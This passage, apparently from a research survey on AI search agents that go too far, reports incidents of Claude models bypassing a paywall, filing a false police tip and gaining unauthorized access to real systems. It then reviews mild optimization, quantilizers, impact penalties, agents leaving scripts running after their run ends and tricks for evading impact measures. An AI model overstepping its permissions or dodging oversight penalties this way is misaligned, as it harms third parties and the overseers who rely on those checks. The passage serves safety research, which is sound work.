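| University server | The result of a scientific analysis | An error from a public tool | Finishing a calculation |
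| Real form used in place of a practice one | A completed form | The practice form wouldn't open | Finishing a form |
| False police tip | A completed example task | Nothing | Form-filling practice |

The first two cases are the closest to over-persistent search. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) gives one example of restricted data, a state agency's database that Claude queried without paying the fee. Later that month, Anthropic confirmed a case in Georgia that fits this description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall, Anthropic Confirms* (2026), employees were using the model to collect public data for a statistics project. Without being asked, it obtained access to vote totals that the state normally provides for a fee. It didn't reach individual voter records or change anything.

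In the Georgia case, the agent should have reported that the data existed and what it cost, and let the employees decide whether to pay. Anthropic didn't say in its statement how long the model had looked for a free source first, so the case shows that an agent got past a barrier to get data, but not that it did so after a long search.

In the next two cases, the agent also hit an obstacle and continued in a way nobody had approved, but it wasn't looking for a missing fact. A rule that counts useless search results would have missed both cases, but one triggered by a failed tool or an unavailable page might have caught them.

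Claude Haiku 4.5 met no obstacle when it sent the police tip described earlier, because filling in forms was the kind of task it had been set. A ban on submitting forms would have prevented the tip, but better judgment about when to stop searching would not. The tip did little harm, because a spam filter caught it before it reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). But the police did not learn of it until October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*), about three months after it was sent.

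It is unknown how common such incidents are. Rijo points out that Anthropic did not report the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. Most of the cases come from evaluations, partly because they involve so many runs. Park notes that Anthropic runs a single evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times, so even rare behavior turns up. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures, though users routinely give agents ambiguous tasks.

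More serious incidents that came to light in the summer of 2026 began differently. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four in which Claude gained unauthorized access to real systems. The models were doing hacking exercises and had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left them connected. In a separate exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, internet access was deliberate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs.

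The assigned task in all of these exercises was to break into something, so they are poor evidence about what happens when an ordinary search runs out of permitted sources. But they share one suspected cause with the data-seeking cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer incidents partly to weak operational security and partly to the models, including their "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task".

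### Going too far without an obstacle

An agent can also exceed its task when nothing is blocking it. Researchers call it overeagerness when an agent is trying to achieve the user's goal but does more than the user asked for. The supplier agent might find the current price and then correct the old one in the company's purchasing files without being asked.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, reports that in one benchmark, coding agents given realistic prompts took harmless but out-of-scope actions at rates of up to 17.1%. That rate isn't comparable with the 18.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash in ImpasseBench, which counts attempts to do things such as guess passwords, and counts them only when the agent was blocked.

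Rashidi found that none of the survey's papers on access control addresses overeagerness. Access controls limit what an agent can do, but an overeager agent often stays within those limits. The supplier agent, for example, may have permission to edit the purchasing files because other tasks require it. Neither remedy in ImpasseBench would help, because both depend on the agent running into a fault, and here the search has succeeded.

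## Limiting how hard an agent optimizes

Tickets and monitors are used after something has blocked an agent. AI safety researchers have also worked on a more general idea, mild optimization, which means building agents that don't optimize very hard in the first place. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives the example of a powerful AI that has to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, while a harder optimizer keeps looking for ways to raise its score in the twentieth decimal place and might end up filling galaxies with pink cars.

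People rarely specify a goal perfectly, and the harder an agent searches, the more likely it is to find a plan that scores well only because of a mistake in the specification. Telling the agent to minimize its side effects doesn't limit how hard it optimizes, since it might then take strange measures to eliminate even the smallest ones.

### Why a low bar is not enough

Capping an AI's goal may not make it stop. Suppose the AI scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. It then gains nothing from a second pink car in itself, but it can never be certain that the first car is pink, and it will prefer a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success to one with a 0.999 chance. If it can always do something more to raise the probability, it never has a reason to stop.

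One possible solution is satisficing, Simon's method of taking the first option that is good enough. The AI could accept any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success. This threshold allows it to stop after painting the car, but also allows the plan that fills galaxies. It doesn't determine which acceptable plan the AI will choose.

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that turning into a maximizer may be an acceptable plan for a satisficer. By the satisficer's own measure, a maximizer can be expected to do at least as well as a satisficer. So if the satisficer has some plan that meets its threshold, becoming a maximizer and then choosing what to do would meet it too. For a system that can easily rewrite itself, that may be simpler than working out the original plan.

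A reader of Armstrong's post added a case in which a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. A game-show contestant wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she refuses. A satisficer would accept the 9, so her expected prize before the toss is only 8.5. If she makes herself a maximizer, she will refuse the 9 and get 10, which raises her expected prize to 9. Another reader replied that she doesn't need to rewrite herself if she can commit to a whole strategy in advance, though she would then act like a maximizer anyway.

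Others objected that a satisficer already above its bar has no reason to change. Armstrong answered that it has no reason not to change either, because it is indifferent among all plans that clear the bar. The word "want" in the title is therefore too strong. The argument shows that a satisficer can become a maximizer despite its bar, but not that it usually will.

A satisficer can also get a similar result without changing itself, by building something else that maximizes. The supplier agent might write a script that queries the supplier's website every second until a new price appears, then report that it is handling the matter and end its own run while the script keeps going.

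### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design that does specify how the agent chooses among acceptable plans. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, her quantilizer starts from a base distribution of ordinary actions, for example one that weights each action by how likely a person would be to take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility, or how well it expects them to serve its goal, and picks at random from the top fraction q. It imitates the base distribution when q = 1 and becomes a maximizer as q approaches zero.

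An action in the top fraction with base probability p(a) has probability p(a)/q under the quantilizer, and every other action has probability zero. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. It follows that for any cost c that is never negative,

expected c under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected c under the base distribution

This holds even for costs nobody has thought of, which is the main attraction of the design. Suppose one ordinary action in 10,000 does serious harm, and q = 0.01. The quantilizer then does harm at most 1% of the time, and reaches that rate only if all the harmful actions are among the top-scoring 1%. If harm is unrelated to the score, the rate stays at 1 in 10,000. A maximizer would do harm every time if the top-scoring action were harmful.

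Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on cost achieves a higher expected utility. To stay within the limit for every possible cost, a strategy can't multiply any action's probability by more than 1/q, so the best strategy multiplies the probabilities of the top-scoring actions by 1/q and drops the rest.

The same limit applies to rare successes. If only one in 10,000 ordinary actions would solve a problem, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 solves it at most 1% of the time. Arbital raises a similar concern about good long-run outcomes that are very unlikely by default.

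The guarantee depends on the quality of the base distribution. MIRI argues that a quantilizer won't hand its decisions to a maximizer if doing so is very unlikely under the base distribution. But many software agents routinely start other agents, so a base distribution drawn from their normal behavior might not rule this out. Quantilizing also works badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences, because the quantilizer may multiply the harms without keeping the benefits that offset them.

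Limiting each choice separately can give weaker protection over many steps. Suppose an agent makes ten tool calls and picks each one separately from the top half of its options. If the harms of the calls add up, the total is at most twice the base rate. But some harms come from a combination of calls, such as reading private data and then sending it out, and a particular sequence of ten calls can become 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely. Quantilizing over whole plans avoids this, but there are usually far too many plans to sort. Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, discusses a training method that limits optimization across steps by rewarding each action according to whether a person thinks it is a good idea.

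### What this implies for stopping

An agent can quantilize without sorting all its options. Suppose it draws plans at random from the base distribution, evaluates each one without carrying it out, and then carries out the first that clears a fixed bar. Let q be the chance that a random plan clears the bar. The probability that the agent ends up with a particular acceptable plan a is

p(a) + (1 − q)p(a) + (1 − q)²p(a) + … = p(a)/q

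These are exactly a quantilizer's probabilities, so satisficing is mild if the options arrive as random draws from a safe base distribution. The agent needs 1/q draws on average, so its harm rate is at most the base rate multiplied by the average number of draws. In the earlier example with uniform quality, a bar of 0.8 required five draws on average and a bar of 0.95 required twenty, which limits the harm rate to five and twenty times the base rate, respectively.

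But someone who sets a bar may not know q. Suppose only one ordinary plan in 10,000 would now get the valve price, and that plan is to break into the distributor's database. An agent that keeps drawing until something clears the bar will eventually choose the break-in. The bound still holds, but it equals 10,000 times 1 in 10,000, or 1, so it rules nothing out. Too high a bar can also prevent a search from ending. In the model in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), exploration never settles down if the satisfaction level is too high.

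Limiting the number of draws fixes this. If the agent considers at most n plans and then hands the task back, no plan becomes more than n times as likely as it was under the base distribution, however high the bar is set. With a limit of 20 draws, the chance of a break-in is at most 0.2%.

Another common method, called best-of-n, is to draw n options and take the one with the highest score. A harmful option can win only if it is among the n, so if each draw is harmful with probability h, the chance of choosing a harmful one is at most

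1 − (1 − h)ⁿ ≤ nh

With h at 1 in 10,000 and n = 100, this comes to 0.995%, just under the 1% limit for a quantilizer with q = 0.01. The expected cost of the chosen option is also at most n times the base cost, because no single option can cost more than all the drawn options combined.

Researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far best-of-n departs from its base. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives an upper bound of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for ten draws and 3.6 for a hundred. Going from ten draws to a hundred can make a rare harm ten times as likely, even though the bound rises only modestly.

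These results assume that the draws are independent and come from the base distribution, and that evaluating an option doesn't change anything in the world.

### When looking has effects

The assumption that looking is harmless often fails for a tool-using agent, because the agent learns what an option is worth by trying it. The supplier agent, for example, has to submit the quote form to find out what it returns.

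Suppose an agent makes 100 tool calls, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing harm. The chance that at least one does harm is about 1%, even if the agent recognizes every harmful result and would never choose it. When every call has effects, the expected total harm from n calls is exactly n times the expected harm of one call, and choosing carefully among the results doesn't reduce it. The agent can lower the total only by making fewer calls or safer ones. If only the chosen option had effects, that total would be the worst case, and an agent that scores options well could do much better.

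The draws aren't independent either, since an agent reads each result and tries something different. Suppose the first ten calls use up the ordinary options and each has a 1 in 10,000 risk of harm, while each later call has a 1 in 100 risk. Fifty calls then cause 0.4 harmful events on average, about 80 times the 0.005 expected from the base rate. These numbers are invented, but in ImpasseBench every detected unsafe request came after the agent had evidence that it was blocked, which suggests that the risk rises during a run. The simple bound is therefore a reasonable guide for choosing among n drafts of an answer, but not for a long series of tool calls.

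### When the highest score is wrong

Searching longer can also make the chosen option worse if the highest scores are systematically wrong. In the optimizer's curse, by contrast, random errors make the best-looking option seem better than it is, but searching longer can still improve the choice.

Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. An option's true quality equals its score, except that the top-scoring 1% of options are worthless and score well only because of a scoring flaw. The table shows the average true quality of the chosen option under two rules that use the same average number of draws.

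| Average number of draws | Best of n | First option above a bar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 (no bar) |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.85 (bar at 0.8) |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.85 (bar at 0.9) |
| 20 | 0.77 | 0.78 (bar at 0.95) |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.00 (bar at 0.99) |

Best-of-n performs best at about ten draws, and with a hundred it does worse than picking one option at random. A moderate threshold does better because it doesn't favor the highest-scoring options among those that pass. A threshold of 0.99 is the worst choice, since every option that passes it is worthless.

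Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that under fairly general conditions, the true quality of best-of-n rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction once as n grows. When it rises and then falls, they call the peak the hacking threshold.

They tested this on 800 prompts, with 12,600 responses to each from a small language model. One reward model, a program that scores responses, stood in for true quality. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences and used the smaller models to choose responses. In some cases, they corrupted 25% of the training labels first. In some runs, true quality rose and then fell as n increased. In others, the smaller model's scores were misleading from the start, so picking one response at random worked best. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language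 Model Alignment* (2025) cites an earlier experiment with 25% label noise in which results got worse beyond 16 draws.

Khalaf and colleagues offer a method for finding the best n, but it requires a sample of responses with known true quality. They also tested a softer rule that picks one of the n responses at random, favoring those with higher scores. In an artificial setup where the scores were wrong only for the top 5% of responses, a well-tuned version of this rule improved true quality by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead proposes lowering the scores of responses that look unlike the model's typical ones.

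In these experiments, the models chose among finished texts. An agent that runs twenty searches may instead be combining facts from all of them, which isn't optimizing in this sense. The danger arises when an agent keeps trying until its result passes some check, for example by rewriting a program until the tests pass.

### Charging for thought and time

Another way to make an agent milder is to penalize it for effort. Kinniment (2022), in *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, models an agent that is penalized for the computation it uses to choose a plan. Candidate plans have random values, and the penalty for evaluating each one is the same, so the agent should stop searching once it finds a plan whose value is at least Weitzman's reservation value.

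Such an agent behaves like a satisficer, but it still maximizes its total score, which includes a penalty for thinking. In this simple model, it therefore has no reason to turn itself into a different kind of maximizer. It might even switch itself off when the penalty for further thinking would exceed the possible gain.

The main objection is that the agent could avoid the penalty on thinking by having another system think for it. Kinniment replies that the penalty applies until then, so the agent is likely to settle for the first good-enough plan, which probably won't be the one that avoids the penalty. But a single escape removes both the penalty and the mildness it produced. If the chance of escape were 1% per step, the chance of at least one escape in 100 steps would be about 63%. Kinniment acknowledges this problem and doesn't expect a simple version of the idea to produce stable mildness.

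The regress Radner pointed out also applies here, because deciding how long to think takes thought. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) revisits a similar argument by the economist Reinhard Selten. A real agent would have to estimate the value of more thinking by a rule of thumb, and the estimate could be wrong.

A related proposal penalizes elapsed time instead. The agent chooses a finishing time T to maximize U(T) − λT, where U is the value of the result at that time and λ is the penalty per hour. If U lies between 0 and 1 and λ is 0.01, the agent never works for more than 100 hours. Time is easy to measure, and it still counts when the agent hands work to another system.

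But a fast plan can still be unsafe. Suppose the supplier's sales staff take two days to answer a request for the current price. Waiting for them lowers the score by 0.48, to 0.52, while breaking into the distributor's database takes a few minutes and keeps the score near 1. The time penalty therefore favors the break-in over asking people, who are slow. It also doesn't prevent the agent from leaving something running after time T, like the script that queries the supplier's website.

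### Aiming for a target instead of a maximum

A satisficer accepts any plan that meets its minimum, so it never rules one out for being too extreme. Aspiration-based designs give the agent a target that it should neither fall short of nor exceed. In the basic version, the agent aims for a set expected value of some quantity. It can always achieve this if the value lies between the lowest and highest expected values available to it, because it can choose randomly, with suitable probabilities, between a plan that falls short and one that overshoots.

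Suppose a purchasing agent has to order 100 valves on average. It could toss a coin to decide between ordering none and ordering 200. If valves come in boxes of 80 and 110, it could instead order the smaller box with probability 1/3 and the larger with probability 2/3. Both policies meet the target, but the second is plainly more sensible. Many policies usually meet a given target, and the designers want the agent to choose safer ones, such as those that change its surroundings less. They advise against strictly minimizing any one measure of danger, because the agent would then be optimizing hard for a measure that might be flawed.

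An overly ambitious target can still force the agent into extreme actions. Suppose the quote form has a 30% chance of producing the price and the break-in has a 99% chance. To reach a 90% chance overall, the agent must break in 87% of the time. If its safety criteria exclude the break-in, the agent can't meet the target and has to report that. The guarantee also requires an accurate model of what each action leads to. The basic design doesn't prevent an agent from causing another system to maximize on its behalf.

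These designs are hard to apply to current language models. They require a hand-written decision rule separate from the agent's model of the world, but a language model learns how to make decisions during training.

### Bounded goals in practice

A language model given a bounded goal may not keep to it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini on simple control tasks, with ten runs of 100 steps per model. In one task, the model had to keep a randomly drifting level within 10 points of a target. It chose how much to add at each step and saw its rewards and penalties. Both models mostly succeeded and added nothing when the level was too high.

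With two independent levels to control, both models often did well for a while and then drove one level far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini increased the amount it added by 5 at a time until it was adding 325 per step, and the level ended nearly 11,000 above its target of 100. By then, each addition earned at most a few hundred points, while the penalty for the excess was about 110,000 points per step. In another task, where the models had to balance two growing totals, an explicit reminder about balance improved their performance but did not eliminate failures.

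Pihlakas and Kuriakose say these failures resemble a runaway optimizer. But the model was losing points heavily, so it can't have been maximizing its reward. They suggest, as one explanation, that the models began to imitate their recent actions instead of responding to the task, which could also explain why agents repeat the same failed call. Both models are small and date from 2024, and the researchers report examples rather than failure rates, so it is unclear how common the problem is in newer models.

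A capped reward can also make an agent stop too soon. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes agents trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error, with a bonus for relieving a simulated need. The bonus was provably capped, and solving the assigned task would have earned the most reward at every setting the researchers checked. The agents still learned to relieve the need and end the run without solving the task. When agents could refill the signal themselves, they did worse than with no signal, but a modest penalty for refilling it was enough to get them to solve the task again.

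## Charging an agent for the effects of its search

A mild optimizer can still do harm if the first good-enough plan it considers is a harmful one. An impact penalty addresses the harm more directly, by subtracting from the agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent changes its surroundings. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write most proposals in one form:

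reward = task reward − λ × d(current state, baseline state)

The baseline is the state the designer compares the world with, d measures the difference, and λ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The designer doesn't have to list every possible bad effect. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples. An agent crossing a room could save a few steps by walking through a vase, but it goes around because the penalty for breaking the vase outweighs the time saved. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, which a flat ban on irreversible actions would prevent, but under this method it can break them because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

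### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state, but it gives the agent a reason to prevent changes made by others. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld (a small simulated world of squares) where a conveyor belt carried sushi to a customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so agents with this baseline tended to take it off the belt. A purchasing agent might similarly stop a colleague from updating the price file.

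With an inaction baseline, the agent compares the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. In that case, the customer would still have eaten the sushi. But this baseline can cause offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own work. In another gridworld, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Because the vase breaks in the baseline, the agent kept receiving a penalty while the vase was intact, so it collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

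*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalized once for each change and gains nothing by reversing it. However, this baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks later, the agent isn't penalized, because by then the vase would break even if the agent did nothing. To catch such effects, the agent must compare what it predicts would happen if it took the action and then did nothing with what would happen if it did nothing from the start.

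### Measuring the change

Krakovna and colleagues' measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline → s) − R(current → s), 0)

R is 1 if the agent is already in state s and 0 if it can't get there. If getting there takes n steps, R is γⁿ, where γ is at most 1.

Suppose a file can be in folder A, in folder B, or deleted, and γ is 0.99. The file starts in A, and the agent can move or delete it in one step. Moving it to B makes state A one step away, a loss of 0.01, so the average loss over the three states is about 0.003. Deleting it permanently makes both A and B unreachable, and the average loss is about 0.66, roughly 200 times the loss from moving it. A simpler measure, the difficulty of getting back to the baseline, would give the same maximum penalty for permanently deleting one file or a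 hundred.

Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), replaces states with a set of auxiliary goals. For each goal i, Qᵢ(a) is the value the agent could achieve if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty is

λ × Σ|Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / ΣQᵢ(nothing)

Suppose doing nothing leaves three goals with values of 10, 6 and 4, and an action changes them to 10, 3 and 5. The absolute changes add up to 4 and the original values to 20, so the penalty is (4/20)λ, or 0.2λ.

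AUP penalizes an agent for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. An agent that obtains an administrator's password has broken nothing, but it can now do many things it couldn't do before. Relative reachability would not penalize this, because it counts only losses.

### What the experiments found

Turner and colleagues compared several penalties in five gridworlds. Every agent in the table planned ahead with a perfect model of its world, except the one with no penalty.

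| Penalty | Push a crate into a corner | Bump into a person | Disable the off switch | Put the vase back | Block a delivery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Passed | Passed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Failed |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Passed | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed |
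| AUP, stepwise, losses only | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| AUP, stepwise, all changes | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |

The auxiliary goals were random and carried no information about crates or people, yet about five were enough in the crate test. According to the researchers, this is because a change that ruins one goal tends to ruin many others. They expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it used the stepwise baseline and penalized gains. An AUP agent that learned without a model of the world failed the off-switch test because it couldn't predict the delayed effect of disabling the switch.

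In these gridworlds, reaching the goal ends the run, after which the agent can pursue no auxiliary goal. Finishing the task therefore causes the largest possible loss of that ability, and when λ was above 1, the agent never finished. A designer who applied AUP to a search agent would have to exempt stopping from the penalty.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules and an agent can accidentally damage fragile ones. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP there with a single auxiliary goal derived from the agent's random exploration. On the four tasks, AUP caused 28% to about 75% as much damage as the same learning method without a penalty, and it earned less reward on only one. A cruder penalty for every changed cell prevented more damage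 than AUP on two tasks, but agents trained with it usually earned no reward on the task where new cells kept appearing. When the researchers set λ too high, the AUP agent stopped moving.

### Penalties for language-model agents

A language-model agent usually has no list of possible states and no reliable way to compute Q-values. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, therefore replace the Q-values with scores from other models, called overseers. The agent picks the action a that maximizes

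U(a) − λ × Σ|qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

where U is the agent's own estimate of the action's value, qᵢ is the score from overseer i, and a₀ is a cautious default action.

The system also adjusts λ after each step by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is the harm observed, α is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.10, a violation raises λ by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01. Nine clean steps therefore offset the increase from one violation, which keeps the long-run violation rate near 10%.

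The researchers tested this on text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that tracks ethical violations such as stealing and deception. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. In one game, the violation rate was 21.5% with no penalty and 10.9% with a target of 10%. Average reward fell from 54 to 49, but with only ten runs, the difference could be due to chance. Always taking the default action produced no violations but earned only 35.

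The test was favorable in that the agent always had a known safe option. Its default at each step was the action with the fewest violations, according to the same counts that defined harm. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling a long-run rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. An average of one violation in ten steps may be tolerable in a game, but not if each violation is a false police report.

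### Trying harmless looks first

Many training penalties apply to an agent's effort rather than the effects of its actions. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on the language model of that name, describes one penalty for successful answers that are too long and another for faulty tool calls, such as those with malformed arguments. These penalties can reduce waste, but neither would apply to a short, correctly formatted call that sends a quote request in the company's name.

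A fixed charge per call has the same weakness. In the earlier example, each look cost 0.02 and had a reservation value of 0.8. Now suppose some looks also carry a 1% chance of harm as bad as losing six perfect answers. Their expected harm is 0.06, which brings their total cost to 0.08. The reservation value z then satisfies

(1 − z)²/2 = 0.08

which gives z = 0.6. By Weitzman's rule, the agent should try the harmless looks first and never take a risky one if it already has a result above 0.6.

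Suppose there are five harmless sources and many risky ones, all with the same spread of quality. An agent that ignores the harm has no reason to try the harmless sources first. Even if it does, its best answer will still be below 0.8 in 33% of runs, and it will then go on to risky sources, making an average of 1.6 risky looks per run across all runs. An agent that counts the harm goes on to risky sources in only 8% of runs and averages 0.19 risky looks, a reduction of 88%. However, it settles for an answer between 0.6 and 0.8 in a quarter of runs.

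Raising the charge to 0.08 for every call would be a poor substitute. The agent would stop once it had a result worth 0.6, even when it had only harmless sources left to search. If there were many of these, its average result after subtracting the true cost of searching would fall from 0.80 to 0.75, and it would still have no reason to prefer harmless sources to harmful ones.

Counting a call's side effects can also change which call the supplier agent should make next. Suppose the current price is worth 1, the old price is worth 0.7, and each call subtracts 0.02 from the payoff. Another search has a 10% chance of finding the current price, and the quote form has a 90% chance. Their reservation values are 0.80 and about 0.98, so the agent should send the form first. If sending it also does 0.27 of expected harm, by revealing the company's plans and starting an unwanted sales conversation,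 its reservation value falls to about 0.68, which is less than the old price is worth. The agent should then try one more search and, if that fails, report the old price without sending the form.

A charge is suitable only for calls the agent is allowed to make. If breaking into the distributor's database merely carried a high charge, a valuable enough answer would justify the break-in, so the harness should prohibit it instead.

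### Putting a number on effects

The 0.06 and 0.27 above are invented, and an agent on the open web has no reliable way to calculate such numbers. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is feasible only in a tiny world. A practical alternative is to sort tool calls into classes and assign each class a penalty.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what an agent knows from what it has changed. The harness can always remove knowledge by deleting text from the agent's context, but it can only sometimes undo changes. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, sort tools into four types: those that only compute, those that read, those that make correctable changes, and those that are destructive. They count sending an email as destructive because the recipients may have read it, even though sending it only adds a message to the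 mailbox.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, classify 536 tools on a five-level scale of reversibility. Deliberately sending content to outsiders is assigned the least reversible level, even if the sender can delete the message later, and so is any call the system doesn't recognize. The class also depends on a call's arguments, because a tool such as a browser can both read a page and submit a form. For 118 of the 481 tools compared, the researchers' draft class differed from the one implied by the tool's own hints about whether it is read-only or destructive. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 tools with help from an AI system, only 75 of the resulting ratings matched the draft. Some of the mismatches came from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. An agent's penalty could therefore depend heavily on who labeled its tools, and these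 comparisons don't show which labels are right.

Another option is to count unauthorized changes instead of estimating their size. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this with 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, each with a list of permitted changes. Eleven models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The count doesn't measure how harmful the changes were. It also excludes reads, so it would miss a case like the one in Georgia, where Claude got past a paywall to obtain vote totals without changing anything. A penalty for changes to the world would probably miss it too, so an agent's right to read something needs a separate check.

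### Late effects and attempts to undo them

The effects of submitting a quote form may not appear until a salesperson calls a week later. An agent that waits to observe the harm can send many more forms in the meantime. Overman and Bayati prove that their method still controls the long-run rate of violations when feedback arrives after a fixed delay, but only by allowing more violations at the start. For a slow effect, the agent has to be penalized when it acts, based on a prediction of the harm.

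The prediction depends on what would otherwise have happened. Arbital's *Low impact* describes a problem, which it credits to Stuart Armstrong, in which two AIs back each other up. Each predicts that if it did nothing, the other would do the task, so each measures its own impact as almost zero. A team of search agents could have the same problem if the harness reassigns unfinished work. Any agent could then send the quote form without a penalty, because it would predict that another agent would have sent it anyway.

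An agent should undo some of its effects but not others. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it on the way out so that the wind doesn't knock over a vase. The supplier agent should likewise cancel a quote request it no longer needs. But it should not delete the request from the company's sent mail, because that only hides what it did. The stepwise baseline gives the agent no incentive to do either, while the inaction baseline can reward both.

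Exactly reversing an agent's action can still do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file erased edits that someone else had made since. Deleting a database table that the agent had created could also remove a row that another user had added, while leaving the database exactly as it was before the agent acted. A penalty that compares only the start and end of the run would record no impact.

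### When the penalty discourages checking

If λ is too high, the agent avoids useful actions as well as harmful ones. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range of λ can be very narrow, so a designer who lowers it in steps may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm. Krakovna and colleagues chose the weight for each gridworld using a performance score based on the designer's true preferences. The designer of a real agent wouldn't have such a score.

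*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that caution can reduce language-model agents' task performance. Its system looks for a sequence of actions that would undo a proposed change, scores how well that sequence would work, and blocks the change if the score is below 0.8. On simulated airline customer-service tasks, this raised the average task score of the four weaker agents by 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered the scores of the two stronger ones by 0.07 and 0.12. On retail tasks, five of the six agents did worse. The task scores don't measure harm prevented, so some of the losses may have been worthwhile.

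The main danger in penalizing search is that the penalty will fall on checks. Lin and colleagues found that agents already tend to act before gathering the required evidence, and a penalty on every lookup would give them another reason to do so. One of Kovalenko and Redchych's rules is that an agent should read whatever it is about to change. The penalty for such reads should cover no more than the resources they use.

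*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) warns that blocking an agent from repeating failed calls makes it more persistent, and that it may do more damage by trying new calls than by staying stuck.

An impact estimate that is too crude to use as a penalty can still help an agent decide when to ask a person. Lindner and colleagues suggest using large estimated impacts to choose which actions to raise with a person, as does Arbital. The supplier agent would then ask the manager before sending the form, instead of weighing 0.27 against the value of knowing the price.

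### Why low impact also needs mildness

An agent that maximizes reward minus measured impact will search hard for ways to lower that measurement. Arbital argues that this search would tend to exploit even a subtle flaw in the measure.

Suppose the harness penalizes submitting a form but not fetching a webpage. Some websites accept form data in a web address, so the agent could avoid the penalty by fetching an address that contains the quote request. If one plan in a thousand does this and scores better than any plan that doesn't, an agent that picks the best of five plans will choose such a plan about 0.5% of the time, and one that picks the best of a thousand will do so 63% of the time.

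Mildness alone isn't enough either, because an agent that accepts the first plan likely to produce the price may well send the form openly. Arbital therefore recommends combining mildness with low impact, so that the agent gets its impact fairly low and then stops trying to reduce it. The supplier agent could consider a few plans, take the first that is good enough and has an acceptably low impact, and hand the task back if none qualifies. This still depends on the trick being rare among ordinary plans. If one plan in ten used it, a set of five would include at least one such plan 41% of the time.

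## Training agents to stop at the right point

Developers usually train search agents by reinforcement learning, so what an agent learns about stopping depends on how its attempts are scored. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports that most leading search agents are trained with a score of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else.

### What outcome-only training teaches

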